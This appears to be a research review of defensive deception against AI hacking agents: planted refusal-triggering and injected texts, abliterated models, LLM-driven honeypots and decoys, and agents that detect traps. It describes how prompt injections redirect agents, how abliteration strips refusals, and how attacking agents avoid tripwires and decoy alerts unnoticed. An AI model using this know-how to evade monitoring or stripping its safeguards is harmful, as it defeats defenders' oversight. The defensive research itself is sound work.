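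The test used the AWS account described in the previous section. Tracebit added one decoy secret whose value was a short piece of text, and compared the results with those from runs in the same account without decoys. It scored 152 runs by agents using five models: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

| Result | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
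| Reached administrator rights | 57% | 5% |
| Also left a lasting way back in | 36% | 1% |
| Completed at least one of ten attack paths | 91% | 15% |
| Average paths completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable attacker of the five, gained administrator rights in 93% of runs without the planted text and in none with it. GLM 5.2's rate fell from 64% to 6%. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but the share of its runs that completed any attack path fell from 80% to 22%. The 152 runs average about 15 per model and condition. Zero successes in 15 runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 18%, so the text may not stop Opus 4.8 every time.

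The subject that worked depended on the model. Text about dangerous biology stopped Claude and Gemini, while Chinese-language text about politically sensitive subjects stopped the Chinese models when Chinese companies hosted them. Tracebit largely avoided hacking as a subject, since any agent that had found the text was clearly willing to hack. It often got better results by combining the sensitive subject with ordinary injection techniques, such as marking the text as an urgent note for AI agents, so some of the effect may come from those techniques.

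Most of the candidate texts failed. A text that makes a model refuse when it is the only thing in the prompt often has no effect after the model has read tens of thousands of tokens about something else. Tracebit first tried its candidates on agents doing routine maintenance in a small simulated account and kept only the ones that still worked there.

A third group of runs, with something harmless in the decoy secret, would have helped separate the effect of the text from the effect of adding a secret, though one extra secret is unlikely to explain a fall from 93% to zero. The text can't stop an agent that hasn't read it yet, and some agents completed less serious attacks before they did. Every run that completed an attack path also set off the decoy's alert, so the defender would still have had a warning.

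Tracebit began selling these decoys four days after it published the results, according to its blog. It hadn't tested any OpenAI models, or Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Fable's safety measures had blocked the attack tests completely. Anthropic had given Tracebit special permission to use Opus for hacking, but Opus's restrictions on other subjects evidently still applied. So if a criminal persuades Opus to hack, for example by describing the attack as a security test, planted text about biology might still stop it.

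### Models that do not refuse

Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that context bombs work only on agents with guardrails. He expects more attackers to run models without guardrails on their own machines.

Two separate protections can stop a model. Training teaches it to refuse certain requests, and the company that hosts it can run programs that check its inputs and outputs and end the session if they find something forbidden. An attacker who downloads a model avoids the host's checks. The attacker can then "abliterate" the model, which means editing its internal numbers to make refusals less likely.

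Such models are easy to get. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, and that people have downloaded some of them millions of times. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, describes a pilot test that found almost no guardrails left on abliterated models. Criminals are interested too. Sophos reported that a ransomware group promoted an uncensored version of Qwen, a Chinese model, in chats that were later leaked.

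In September 2026, Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* described tests of the July texts on Qwen3.8-27B and an abliterated version of it from a group called Blackfrost AI. The texts, which Tracebit had designed to set off the checks that hosts run, stopped neither model. A context bomb can therefore fail even against a model whose refusals are intact. Because the unmodified Qwen also ignored the texts, the tests can't show whether abliteration would defeat a text that works on the original model.

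Tracebit then tried planting an instruction to halt instead, which stopped both versions of Qwen in initial tests. The Blackfrost version comes with standing instructions to treat its operator as the sole authority and never to refuse, yet it still obeyed the defender's text. Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it to tell its operator's instructions from somebody else's. Schneier's objection therefore applies to refusal triggers but not to all planted text.

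Abliteration may also make a model a worse attacker. In 82 runs, the unmodified Qwen gained administrator rights 20.5% of the time and the abliterated builds 2.3%. These percentages fit 8 of 39 runs and 1 of 43, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The abliterated builds took more than twice as long to reach their first critical action. But Blackfrost had changed the model's instructions as well as its internal numbers, and Tracebit doesn't attribute the difference to abliteration alone. Qwen3.8-27B is fairly small, so the result may not hold for the largest downloadable models, which are more capable.

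### Models trained to resist injections

Developers train models to ignore instructions in the material they read, mainly to protect ordinary users' agents from hijacking. The same training helps an attacker's agent ignore instructions planted by a defender, so planting them should become less effective as commercial models become safer to use.

Published success rates for injections vary widely. *AgentShield* (2026) cites benchmarks in which they succeed between 24% and over 50% of the time against leading models, but the models it names, GPT-4o and Llama, are now old. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports 55% for an undefended agent running on GPT-4.1. Neither paper's figures cover the strongest models of late 2026. The closest recent evidence is the November shibboleth study, in which every agent that met a planted injection recognised it. That study used a single published injection, so a more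 carefully disguised one might work better.

Obvious injections can make other planted text less effective. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues put their false statements inside standard injection phrases, most of their techniques worked less often because the model or its host flagged the phrases as suspicious.

An attacker can also add protection to a model that lacks it. *PromptArmor* uses an ordinary language model to check everything an agent is about to read and remove any injected instructions. This works even if the checking model is itself vulnerable to injections. A simpler measure is to remind the agent of its real task, which reduced the success rate of Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' best injected texts against GPT-4o from 70% to 56%.

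Many security researchers doubt that anyone can fix prompt injection completely. According to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never properly solve it, because language models don't inherently distinguish data from instructions. *AgentShield* cites a study of 12 defences in which attackers who knew which defence they faced got past all of them.

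These arguments apply more strongly to criminals' injections than to defenders'. A criminal who wants to hijack a company's assistant can often study its defences and try hundreds of wordings. A defender writes the text in advance, for an unknown model and harness, and may get only one chance before the attacker notices that the agent has stopped. Defenders can make up for some of this disadvantage by practising on the models that attackers are most likely to use, as Tracebit did.

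### Misleading facts

Training an agent to resist prompt injections protects it less against false facts, because a false fact contains no instruction to ignore. The agent also can't disbelieve every file it reads, because it needs some of that information to carry out an attack.

Tracebit tested this in October 2026, by which time it had extended the term "context bomb" to misleading documents. It planted a fake security test report that labelled real targets in the account as decoys. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without any added traps, and in 2 of 40 with the report. Some agents accepted the report's warnings and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched. The result is as striking as July's, and it didn't depend on the model refusing to continue or obeying planted instructions.

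But GPT-6 Astra reached its objectives sooner when the report was there, according to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*. One possible reason is that an agent that doubts the report's list of supposed decoys, or decides to check it, can use it as a list of promising targets. A defender can't choose which model an attacker will use, so a false report that names real targets could guide the most capable attackers to them. Naming only decoys would avoid that risk but would give the agent no reason to leave the real targets alone.

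## Can false targets and dead ends slow or divert an agent?

Planted text can work after an agent reads it once, but a false target has to keep the agent pursuing it over many steps. The defender benefits if the agent runs out of time, attacks the wrong system or leaves with a worthless result. In several tests from 2026, elaborate false targets greatly reduced successful attacks. Simple bait placed beside a real weakness had little effect. The most successful model in the largest test got past the traps in most of its runs.

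### Mazes for web crawlers

The simplest false environments are the mazes that website owners set for crawlers, programs that copy web pages, often to train AI models. A crawler fetches a page, then follows its links to fetch more. Nepenthes, a free program released in 2025, traps crawlers by slowly serving generated pages whose links lead only to more generated pages. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, introduced a similar service, AI Labyrinth, that year. It leads suspected crawlers into AI-written pages through links that people don't see. A visitor that follows several of these links is almost certainly a bot, so the maze is also a tripwire.

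How much a maze slows a crawler depends on how the crawler works. A crawler that keeps 1,000 connections open and loses one to a maze slows down by only 0.1%. Its operator can also limit how many pages it takes from each site.

A link alone usually isn't enough to keep an agent going, but an agent can get stuck too. In a test by Tracebit, an agent running on the Chinese model GLM went through 825 pages of a decoy service, even though it had recognised that the service was effectively endless. The service kept returning the same six fragments.

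### How a false computer keeps an agent busy

AgentSnare, a system built by Wang and colleagues, gives the agent reasons to continue. The defender puts a decoy login for remote maintenance beside a real web application and mentions it where attackers usually look, such as comments in a page's code. An agent that logs in gets what looks like a server's command line, but there is no server behind it. A small language model invents files and databases as the agent asks for them.

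Suppose the agent opens a settings file. The model, which has a record of the agent's earlier commands, makes up contents that include the address of an internal database and the login for an account. When the agent tries the database, the model can invent records that point to another target, so that each step seems to succeed and gives the agent something else to try.

The invented facts must also stay consistent. AgentSnare stores them in a ledger, and ordinary code uses the ledger to answer any later command about something that already exists, so a file the agent deletes stays deleted. It also keeps a map of which discoveries could plausibly lead to which others, so a settings file can reveal a password but not an unrelated way to take over the machine. Before the agent sees a new invented fact, the code checks that it fits the ledger and reveals no real secrets. If the fact fails either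 check, the agent gets an ordinary failure message.

A large model could write the decoys but would be slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a smaller one with 4 billion parameters. For each command in a simulated attack, a larger model wrote several possible replies, and a simulated attacker responded to each one. The reply that most often kept the attacker exploring became a training example. The final training set had 24,807 examples.

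The trained model runs on one graphics card and answers a typical command in about 0.16 seconds, even with 32 attackers connected at once. Holding one agent for one task takes about 134,000 tokens, which would cost roughly $0.30 to $3.60 from a commercial provider, depending on the model. A defender running its own small model pays only for the card and its electricity, however long the agent stays.

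### What happened to the real targets

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare on 15 applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of real web applications with known flaws and an automatic check for successful attacks. The attack tool was a recent version of PentestGPT, running on four models in turn. Each model had three attempts at each application, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt. The table shows how many of the 15 applications each model broke into at least once.

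| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax M3 | GLM-5.3 | Total (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 29 |
| 13 fixed decoys and planted texts | 13 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 29 |
| Cowrie, a honeypot with a ready-made false file system | 9 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd, a honeypot whose replies a model writes | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 13 fixed items, including several kinds that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had proposed, made no difference to the totals. According to the agents' records, six were unrelated to what the agent was trying at the time, and the agents abandoned another five after one or two checks. The last two were tricks with unusual characters and strings, which the agents cleaned up while continuing with a real weakness they had already confirmed.

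AgentSnare left the real application open to attack. On average, half of the agents' tool calls went to the decoy, and once an agent entered it, 57% of its later actions were directed at it. The agents also mistook the decoy for the target. They claimed to have completed the task 724 times, about four times per run, and based 648 of those claims on evidence from the decoy. In a real theft, an agent might stop after the first such claim and give its operator worthless data.

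Part of the effect may come from the limit on tool calls. An agent that spends 100 of its 200 calls on a decoy has 100 left for the real application. Testing agents without decoys and with a limit of 100 calls would show how many of the 29 break-ins they could still manage. An attacker outside the laboratory can raise the limit.

The researchers tested which parts of AgentSnare mattered by removing or replacing them. They used a different attacking model, which broke into six of the 15 applications when they were undefended. It broke into three when AgentSnare used its small model without training, one when a stronger commercial model replaced the small one, and four when that commercial model worked without the ledger and its supporting code. These differences are small, but they suggest that keeping the false world consistent matters as much as using a capable model to write it.

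Wang and colleagues also tested Rouxii, an attack agent that looks for signs of honeypots, on GPT-5.4. It still spent 40% of its calls in the decoy, compared with 38% for the ordinary agent on the same model, and it didn't break into anything. The share of its claims based on decoy evidence fell from 97% to 78%, so its checks made it more careful about what it reported but didn't get it out of the decoy.

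### When the real weakness is easy to find

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) got much weaker results from a similar idea. Their test application had one page with a real flaw that let a visitor read its database, and a separate decoy page that normal users would never visit. A language model writes the decoy's replies using the current request, the earlier exchange and the real application's state. The replies start with small hints of a weakness and show stronger signs of it as the agent's requests become more targeted. Finally, the decoy counterattacks by asking for the secret key that the agent uses to pay for its own model.

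The researchers tested eight attack agents, each on two models, with three runs per combination. That makes 48 runs for each type of defence:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent stole the real data | Runs in which the decoy obtained the agent's key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 (95.8%) | not applicable |
| One fixed false reply | 44 (91.7%) | 0 |
| Changing replies, with the key requested after three exchanges | 43 (89.6%) | 5 (10.4%) |
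| AgentTrap | 38 (79.2%) | 9 (18.8%) |

AgentTrap prevented eight attacks, five of them by two agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small and cheap model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 stole the real data in all 12 of their runs in two other agents, AIDA and Claude Code. Wang, Yu and Sun found that the models in these agents recognised the decoy as an attempt to collect credentials. A trap that didn't ask for credentials might have delayed them for longer.

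The researchers measured how many tokens and how much time the attackers used. The fixed reply was a simple way to increase both, whereas AgentTrap did not consistently increase them the most. The researchers give no figure for the defender's cost of running the model behind the decoy.

The result probably differs from AgentSnare's largely because this target was easier to break into. Agents facing no defence succeeded in 96% of runs here, but in the CVE-Bench test they broke into fewer than half of the model and application pairs, even with three attempts at each. An agent that quickly finds a real weakness has little reason to pursue a decoy. A defender who adds a false target but leaves an obvious flaw open is therefore likely to gain little from it.

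### Moving the attacker to a copy

AgentSnare and AgentTrap both depend on the agent preferring the decoy. The system in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) removes that choice by sending all of an attacker's requests, once it has identified the attacker, to an isolated copy of the application containing false secrets. Researchers had redirected suspicious traffic to a monitored copy as early as 2005, but Roh and colleagues have an AI model plan the bait and test the design against AI attackers.

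Before any attack, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent reads the application's code and lists up to ten places where an attacker is likely to strike. A second agent uses the list to design false pages, hints and credentials. Automatic checks make sure no false page has the same address as a real one.

Ordinary code called a router then handles every request. A typical attack string, or a burst of requests for missing pages, makes a visitor a suspect. Using a false credential, opening a decoy or sending an attack string to one of the predicted places confirms the visitor as an attacker. From then on, the attacker sees only the copy, and each false answer is delayed by two to four seconds.

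Roh and colleagues tested this fixed plan, and a version with stricter routing rules and a model that adds new bait during the attack. They ran each attack once per arrangement:

| Attacker and applications | Break-ins with no defence | With the fixed plan | With live bait and extra rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 from CVE-Bench | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new ones | 15 | 0 | 0 |

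ARTEX, the attack framework described earlier, ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Nine of its 40 runs against the fixed plan on CVE-Bench were invalid, mostly because some agents used a forbidden web tool. Across both sets of applications, the fixed plan had valid runs on 30 applications that ARTEX had broken into without a defence. ARTEX broke into none of them under the fixed plan, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%. The Opus result may also overstate how well the defence works, because the researchers designed the bait using observations of Opus on these same applications.

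With the fixed plan, ARTEX's attack worked on the copy for 14 of the 40 applications in one set of tests and 12 of the 20 in the other. The defence had diverted these attacks to the copy, where they were harmless. It had to act before the attack reached the real application, and across the two sets it typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, within 20 to 27 seconds.

That speed depends on where the attacker looks first. The planning agent listed the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. When a plan omitted it, the router identified ARTEX only because ARTEX also touched a decoy or attacked another place on the list. In one run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a nonexistent upload page before it opened a decoy. An attacker that already knew the flaw could go straight to it.

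Some runs also gave the attacker false results. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs against the two versions of the defence, and in 20 of those 30 it had no working attack. In one report, it concluded from a failed login that a leaked administrator password was a decoy, but then listed a false key from the same file as a real finding. Opus never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

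Planning typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes. The live version added just under $2 per attack without a statistically significant improvement. The defender must also run a second copy of the application.

The main gap in the evidence is that Roh and colleagues didn't compare diversion with blocking. Once the router has identified an attacker, it could refuse further requests, which takes fewer resources. Diversion plausibly has an advantage, because a blocked agent can detect the change and its operator can return from a new address, while a diverted agent may continue for the rest of its allotted time. Roh and colleagues also gave each attacker its own connection, so the router never had to tell visitors apart. On a real website, the router would treat an attacker who changed address as a new visitor.

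A legitimate user sent to the copy by mistake could also get stuck there, since the router never moves anyone back. In 117 tests, an automated visitor that followed ordinary links was never confirmed as an attacker, but it didn't log in, search or upload files.

### Tracebit's nine traps

Tracebit's October 2026 study measured how much time and money an attacker loses to false leads. It covers 773 runs by seven models: Claude Opus, Astra, GPT-5.6 Cyber, GLM, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each agent started with limited rights in an AWS account and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. Each model had roughly ten runs in each condition.

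The account had ordinary decoys in every condition. Tracebit added nine traps, first one at a time and then together. One is a slow recovery service that makes the agent wait and retry. Another, called grandstanding, is meant to persuade the agent to disclose its access and intentions. Most of these traps are designed to waste the agent's effort or steer it away from its targets, unlike the texts Tracebit used in July to trigger refusals.

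| Result | Ordinary decoys only | All nine traps added |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached an objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that did so within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Average objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Model cost per objective | $1.33 | $31.10 |

The cost figures leave out GPT-5.6 Cyber because its records were incomplete. They include money spent on failed runs, so the 23-fold rise mostly reflects how rarely the agents succeeded. Spending per run rose only 1.6- to 3.9-fold. $31 is still very little for an attacker to pay for something like a company's customer database.

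The traps' effect varied widely between models. With all the traps in place, Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek together fell from 39 successful runs out of 40 to none, while GLM succeeded in two of ten runs and Opus in three. Astra succeeded in eight of ten, but its average run lengthened from 9 minutes to 81, its average cost rose from $5.55 to $21.77, and it completed 1.1 objectives per run, down from 2.4. Some of the extra time came after Astra had reached an objective, so 81 minutes overstates the warning a defender would get. But no Astra run reached an objective in the first five minutes.

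An attacker can also run several agents at once. If each Opus agent has a 30% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Five agents would also set off more tripwires than one. Tracebit argues that keeping the agent from its objectives matters more than wasting the attacker's time and money, because some attackers have plenty of time and money.

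#### The false test report

Of the individual traps Tracebit gives results for, the most effective is the false security test report described in the previous section, which labels real targets as decoys. An agent that believes the report leaves those targets alone to avoid setting off an alarm, and may then decide that nothing worth attacking remains.

The report alone was almost as effective against Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek as all nine traps together. Two of 40 runs succeeded with the report alone, compared with none with all the traps. The defender needs only one document, which exploits the agent's caution about decoys. The account did contain real decoys, so an agent that had already noticed one had some reason to believe the report.

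The report helped Astra rather than hindering it, but with all nine traps in place the others evidently outweighed that help.

#### Staged encryption

In staged encryption, the defender leaves encrypted material that looks worth opening, and the agent starts trying to crack it. Encrypting a file takes the defender a moment, but finding the password may take the agent a very large number of guesses. For example, if the password is one of 3.2 million possibilities and the agent can test 1,000 a second, it will need about 27 minutes on average. A better model may choose its guesses more cleverly, but if the password is random, it still has to do the work or give up on the file.

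With this trap, GLM's average time to its first objective rose from 4 to 31.2 minutes. The agent still reached an objective in all ten runs, as it had without the trap. A trap like this therefore can't protect an account by itself, but an extra 27 minutes gives a security team time to act on a tripwire's alert.

These times are easy to compare because every run succeeded. For other traps, the average can mislead because it counts only successful runs. For example, Cyber reached an objective in only four of ten runs with a trap called HTTP parser pressure, and its average time excludes the six failures.

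As in its earlier tests, Tracebit designed both the traps and the account. In a November description of its testing system, Tracebit admits that agents had spotted its fake AWS, found access left behind by earlier agents, and completed attacks that its scoring program missed. It now gives every run a fresh environment and compares each trap with a control on the same model. These precautions are sensible, but nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the study.

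### Do decoys divert models?

In the Honeyquest questionnaire, AI models attacked most of the decoys, but the decoys had no detectable effect on how often the models also marked real weaknesses. This seems to conflict with the results from AgentSnare, where there were no break-ins, and Tracebit, where successful runs fell from 70 to 13.

Much of the conflict comes from differences between the tasks. A model lost nothing by marking a decoy in the questionnaire, whereas an agent in a long attack has a limited number of steps, and the result of each step affects what it tries next.

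The live tests of simple bait mostly agree with the questionnaire. AgentSnare's 13 fixed items prevented no break-ins, and AgentTrap's fixed reply prevented at most two of 46. Ghifiardi's agent bypassed optional decoys and went directly to a real key. But some fixed decoys did work, so being fixed can't fully explain these failures. Cowrie's fixed files cut break-ins from 29 to 19, probably because an agent could explore them for a while. Tracebit's fixed report worked better than almost anything else.

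The report differs from ordinary bait because it contains information about the real targets. Bait gives the agent one more thing to try, but a thorough agent will still try the real targets. A believable warning can make the agent skip them. The Gingerbread House offers little evidence on this question, since its router moves the attacker whether or not the agent prefers the bait.

More capable models seem harder to divert, though not consistently. AgentTrap worked mainly against a small model, and Astra got past Tracebit's traps most of the time. But Cyber, which OpenAI made for security work, failed in all ten runs with the full set of traps, and AgentSnare stopped Opus 4.6, the strongest attacker in its test. That test didn't include Astra or Anthropic's Fable models, so AgentSnare's perfect score may not hold against them.

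One experiment could largely settle the matter. Researchers would build a single environment with several real weaknesses and run models of different strengths in it under five conditions: nothing added, a harmless document, simple bait, a false server that the models can explore, and a false report about the real targets. The same models would also answer one-step questions about snapshots of that environment, to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the bait.

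Each condition would need two tool-call limits, such as 200 and 400. If agents facing decoys broke in as often with the higher limit as agents without decoys did with the lower one, the decoys had mainly used up steps. If they still did not try to exploit the real weaknesses with the higher limit, the false evidence had changed their choice of target. Ten runs per condition would be enough to detect only the largest effects. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 25% fairly reliably would take about 60 runs for each model in each condition.

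## Will attacking agents learn to recognise traps?

Most of the agents in these tests had no preparation for decoys. Real attackers can read the research, so they can tell an agent what to look for or train it on published traps. Recognising a decoy defeats the tripwire only if the agent does so before touching it.

### Why a decoy can look different

A honeypot imitates only the behaviour its programmers built into it. A simple one handles the most common requests and gets the rest wrong, because a complete imitation would take nearly as much work to build as the real system. Many defenders also use the same few free honeypot programs, so anyone who studies one copy of a program can recognise other copies.

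In 2018 Vetterl and Clayton searched the internet for nine honeypot programs. According to *Rouxii*, they recognised 7,605 honeypots, each from a single packet of data, and found that 27% had not been updated for at least 31 months. A honeypot's programmers can remove a telltale sign once somebody publishes it, but the fix helps only the operators who install it. The count is now old, and it covers honeypots open to the whole internet rather than decoys inside companies.

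A false password offers fewer clues that it is a trap, because it does nothing until somebody uses it, but it can look out of place. *PHANTOM* (2026) gives the example of a cloud key in the correct format but with a generic user name, unlike those the organisation uses.

Adding decoy credentials makes an intruder more likely to touch one only if the decoys resemble the real credentials. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) points out that this chance can fall sharply if the intruder can tell which credentials are real.

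### Agents that look for honeypots

Rouxii is an attack agent that scans a machine and decides whether each service on it is real. Its developers compared two versions that differed only in what the model was given to read. One version received only the raw scan results. The other also received an explanation of known honeypot signs and a rule for applying them. The developers tested both versions with three downloadable models of 27 to 32 billion parameters each, running them 12 times on each of 11 network layouts. The decoys came from three free honeypot programs, one imitating remote logins and two imitating industrial equipment.

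The researchers also tested two existing attack tools that had no such explanation:

| Attack tool | Honeypots correctly identified | Real service wrongly called a honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Rouxii with the explanation | 97% | 0.7% |
| Rouxii without it | 19% | 4.9% |
| PentestGPT | 11% | 18.8% |
| HackingBuddy (remote logins only) | 16% | 19.2% |

PentestGPT identified 11% of the honeypots, partly because it got stuck in some runs. It reached a verdict on only 38% of the honeypots and identified 28% of those.

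Both versions of Rouxii had at least one telltale sign available in nearly every case. The models without the explanation mostly failed to interpret it, especially on industrial services, where they identified 11% of the honeypots. So they lacked knowledge that an attacker can supply in a prompt.

The explanation covered the honeypots in the test, so the 97% measures how well a model applies published knowledge. A new kind of decoy may have none of the published signs. AgentSnare, for example, still deceived Rouxii.

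An attacker can also use honeypot recognition to decide where to spend money. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, gave an agent 20 machines: eight honeypots and 12 real, vulnerable systems. The agent checked whether each machine was a honeypot before trying to break in, and again once it seemed to have got in. It could skip any machine it suspected.

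The first check identified four of the eight honeypots and rejected no real machines. Two simpler checks each identified three honeypots and wrongly rejected one in 12 real machines. The second check correctly sorted all 16 machines it examined, but the researchers had configured the honeypots and real machines to differ in exactly what it tested, so it may do worse elsewhere.

With $5 to spend on its model, the agent broke into 3.66 real machines on average, compared with 3.00 for an agent that divided the money equally between machines and 2.33 for one that chose at random. The model, OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025, could break into only four of the 12 at all, so 3.66 was close to the limit. With $1, all three methods did equally badly.

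Recognising honeypots accounts for only part of this advantage. Without the first check, the agent still broke into an average of 3.33 machines, a difference of one machine across three runs. Without the second check, the average was 2.66. Removing the rule that made the agent move on from machines that had already used a lot of its resources had the largest effect, cutting the average to 0.33.

### What caution costs the attacker

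Base rates limit an attacker's checks for honeypots just as they limit a defender's monitoring. Suppose a network has 1,000 machines, 50 of them honeypots. An agent with the prepared Rouxii's error rates would avoid about 48 honeypots and wrongly skip about seven real machines. One with PentestGPT's error rates would avoid five or six honeypots and wrongly skip about 179 real machines, so it would do better to ignore its checks.

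The prepared agent's low false alarm rate was measured on a single real service, a remote login that it classified 142 times. The tests included no real industrial equipment. Company networks contain old and badly configured machines that behave oddly for innocent reasons, so the true rate may well be higher. If it were 5%, the agent in this example would skip about as many real machines as honeypots.

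Suspicion can also change what an agent does after it has classified its targets. The Rouxii researchers asked the models for their next action, then asked again after mentioning that honeypots were present. The prepared models dropped 40.1% of their planned attacks, and the unprepared ones dropped 23.0%. These figures cover real services and honeypots together, so dropping some of the attacks was sensible. But the warned agents in Tracebit's cloud account clearly lost real targets.

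An intruder loses less by skipping a suspicious target when there are others like it. If any administrator key will do, the intruder can ignore a doubtful one when ten more are available. But an intruder who wants one particular customer database has to try it, however suspicious it looks.

### Bait that an intruder can check

Gans published a model in September 2026 that describes when an intruder should trust what it finds. The intruder finds a key, which is a decoy with probability *p*. The intruder gains *G* if it uses a real key and loses *L* if it uses a decoy, for example because the defender shuts it out. If it leaves the key alone, it gains and loses nothing.

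If the intruder can't check the key, using it is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, which is positive as long as *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = 4 and *L* = 6, the intruder uses keys as long as fewer than 40% of them are decoys.

Now suppose the intruder can run a perfect check that the defender doesn't notice, but doing so reduces its expected gain by *c*. It then uses only the real keys, for an expected gain of (1 − *p*)*G* − *c*. The check avoids the expected loss from decoys, *pL*, so it is worth running when *pL* exceeds *c*. The intruder therefore uses keys unchecked only while *p* is at most *c*/*L*, which is 20% when *c* = 1.2 and *L* = 6.

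| Share of decoys | Value of using a key unchecked | Value of checking first | Intruder's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.4 | Use it unchecked |
| 30% | 1.0 | 1.6 | Check it |
| 50% | −1.0 | 0.8 | Check it |
| 80% | −4.0 | −0.4 | Leave it alone |

A decoy alerts the defender only when an intruder uses it, so intruders who can check which keys are real can steal without causing alerts. If 30 of 100 keys are decoys, intruders who can't check will use them all, causing 30 alerts and 70 thefts, while those who can check will commit the same 70 thefts and cause no alerts. If 50 of the keys are decoys, intruders who can't check will stay away and those who can will use all 50 real keys, so the defender gets no alerts in either case. A month without alerts may therefore mean that the decoys have deterred intruders, or that intruders are avoiding the decoys and using the real keys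 unnoticed.

In this model, punishing intruders more severely also gives them more reason to check for decoys. If *L* doubled to 12, they would start checking once 10% of the keys were decoys instead of 20%. Raising the cost of the check is safer for the defender. In this example, intruders would never check if it cost them more than 2.4.

Checks are also worth much less to the intruder if they miss some decoys. A check that still costs 1.2 but misses half the decoys, as Xie and colleagues' first check did, saves the intruder 0.5 × 0.4 × 6 = 1.2 when 40% of the keys are decoys, so it only breaks even. With fewer decoys, the check costs more than it saves, and with more, the intruder does better not to use the keys at all.

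The check must also avoid alerting the defender, and many checks don't. Testing a stolen key with Amazon set off the alarm at Grafana, whereas recognising a decoy from the account number inside it alerts nobody. Before breaking in, Rouxii and the agent from Xie and colleagues both checked the suspected machine by sending it requests. That is fairly safe on the open internet, where scanners contact every address all day. Inside a company's network, nobody has a reason to contact a honeypot, so the same check could raise an alert.

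### Better models and published traps

People who expect deception to become less effective over time can cite how easily the models learned from Rouxii's explanation. A developer could train the same knowledge into a model permanently. Training material is easy to get because researchers publish their traps for others to test. Pasquini and colleagues have released the code for their shibboleth traps and the tools for making new ones. An attacker can run such traps privately and let an agent practise until it reaches real targets without raising an alert.

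Planted instructions will probably lose their effect first, because developers already train models to resist them. Stronger models also cope better with some other traps, as Astra did with Tracebit's.

A capable agent may recover from taking bait without recognising it. In *AgentLSD* (2026), which added traps to hacking exercises, one model solved 87% of the tasks in which it took the bait and 85% of those in which it didn't. A weaker model's success rate fell from 65% to 28% when it took the bait. So traps that rely on wasting an agent's effort may fail as models improve, while tripwires still catch the same agent.

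Tripwires have also worked partly because models tend to identify a trap and then touch it anyway. Defenders shouldn't count on this lasting, because the models seem to lack practice at avoiding alarms more than they lack the ability, and an attacker can easily build a simulation that penalises an agent for every alert.

Training on traps can also make a model reject harmless text. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on their planted text, it avoided most of the traps but also rejected about half of the harmless text. A more capable model might distinguish the two better, but the result doesn't support the idea that training simply removes the problem.

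### What a suspicious attacker still has to do

The opposing argument is that an outsider has to explore because it doesn't know where the valuable data is or which keys work, so an agent that refuses to touch anything doubtful won't get far. However, exploration doesn't always lead to a decoy. Ghifiardi's agent missed the optional decoys without needing to recognise them.

Defenders can also exploit an agent's suspicions by making them slow to check. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, did this for agents that search a program's source code for flaws. In their measurements, checking whether a suspected flaw was real took an agent about 11 times as long as suspecting it. In a typical run, an agent suspected 32 flaws and began to check 24 of them, so time spent on a false one left less for the others.

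The RedHerring system adds code that appears to contain a known type of flaw, in which outside data reaches a dangerous operation. The added code is harmless because the operation runs only if a condition is met, and no input can meet it. The defender can quickly prove that the code is harmless, but the attacker can't.

Suppose, for example, that the program reaches the dangerous operation only if given a whole number whose square leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 77. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can tell that no such number exists, because its square would also leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, and squares leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4. The real decoys replace 77 with the product of two very large primes that the defender keeps secret. Without those primes, deciding whether a suitable number exists is a hard problem, known as quadratic residuosity. RedHerring also has versions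 based on other hard problems, and disguises each condition as ordinary input processing.

In tests on 33 open-source projects, five models found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real flaws when the code contained decoys. The agents used 30.6% to 51.5% of their output tokens to check decoys. An agent warned about the decoys still found 37.2% fewer real flaws than a warned agent searching the same projects without them. Even in code without decoys, the warning reduced the number of flaws an agent found.

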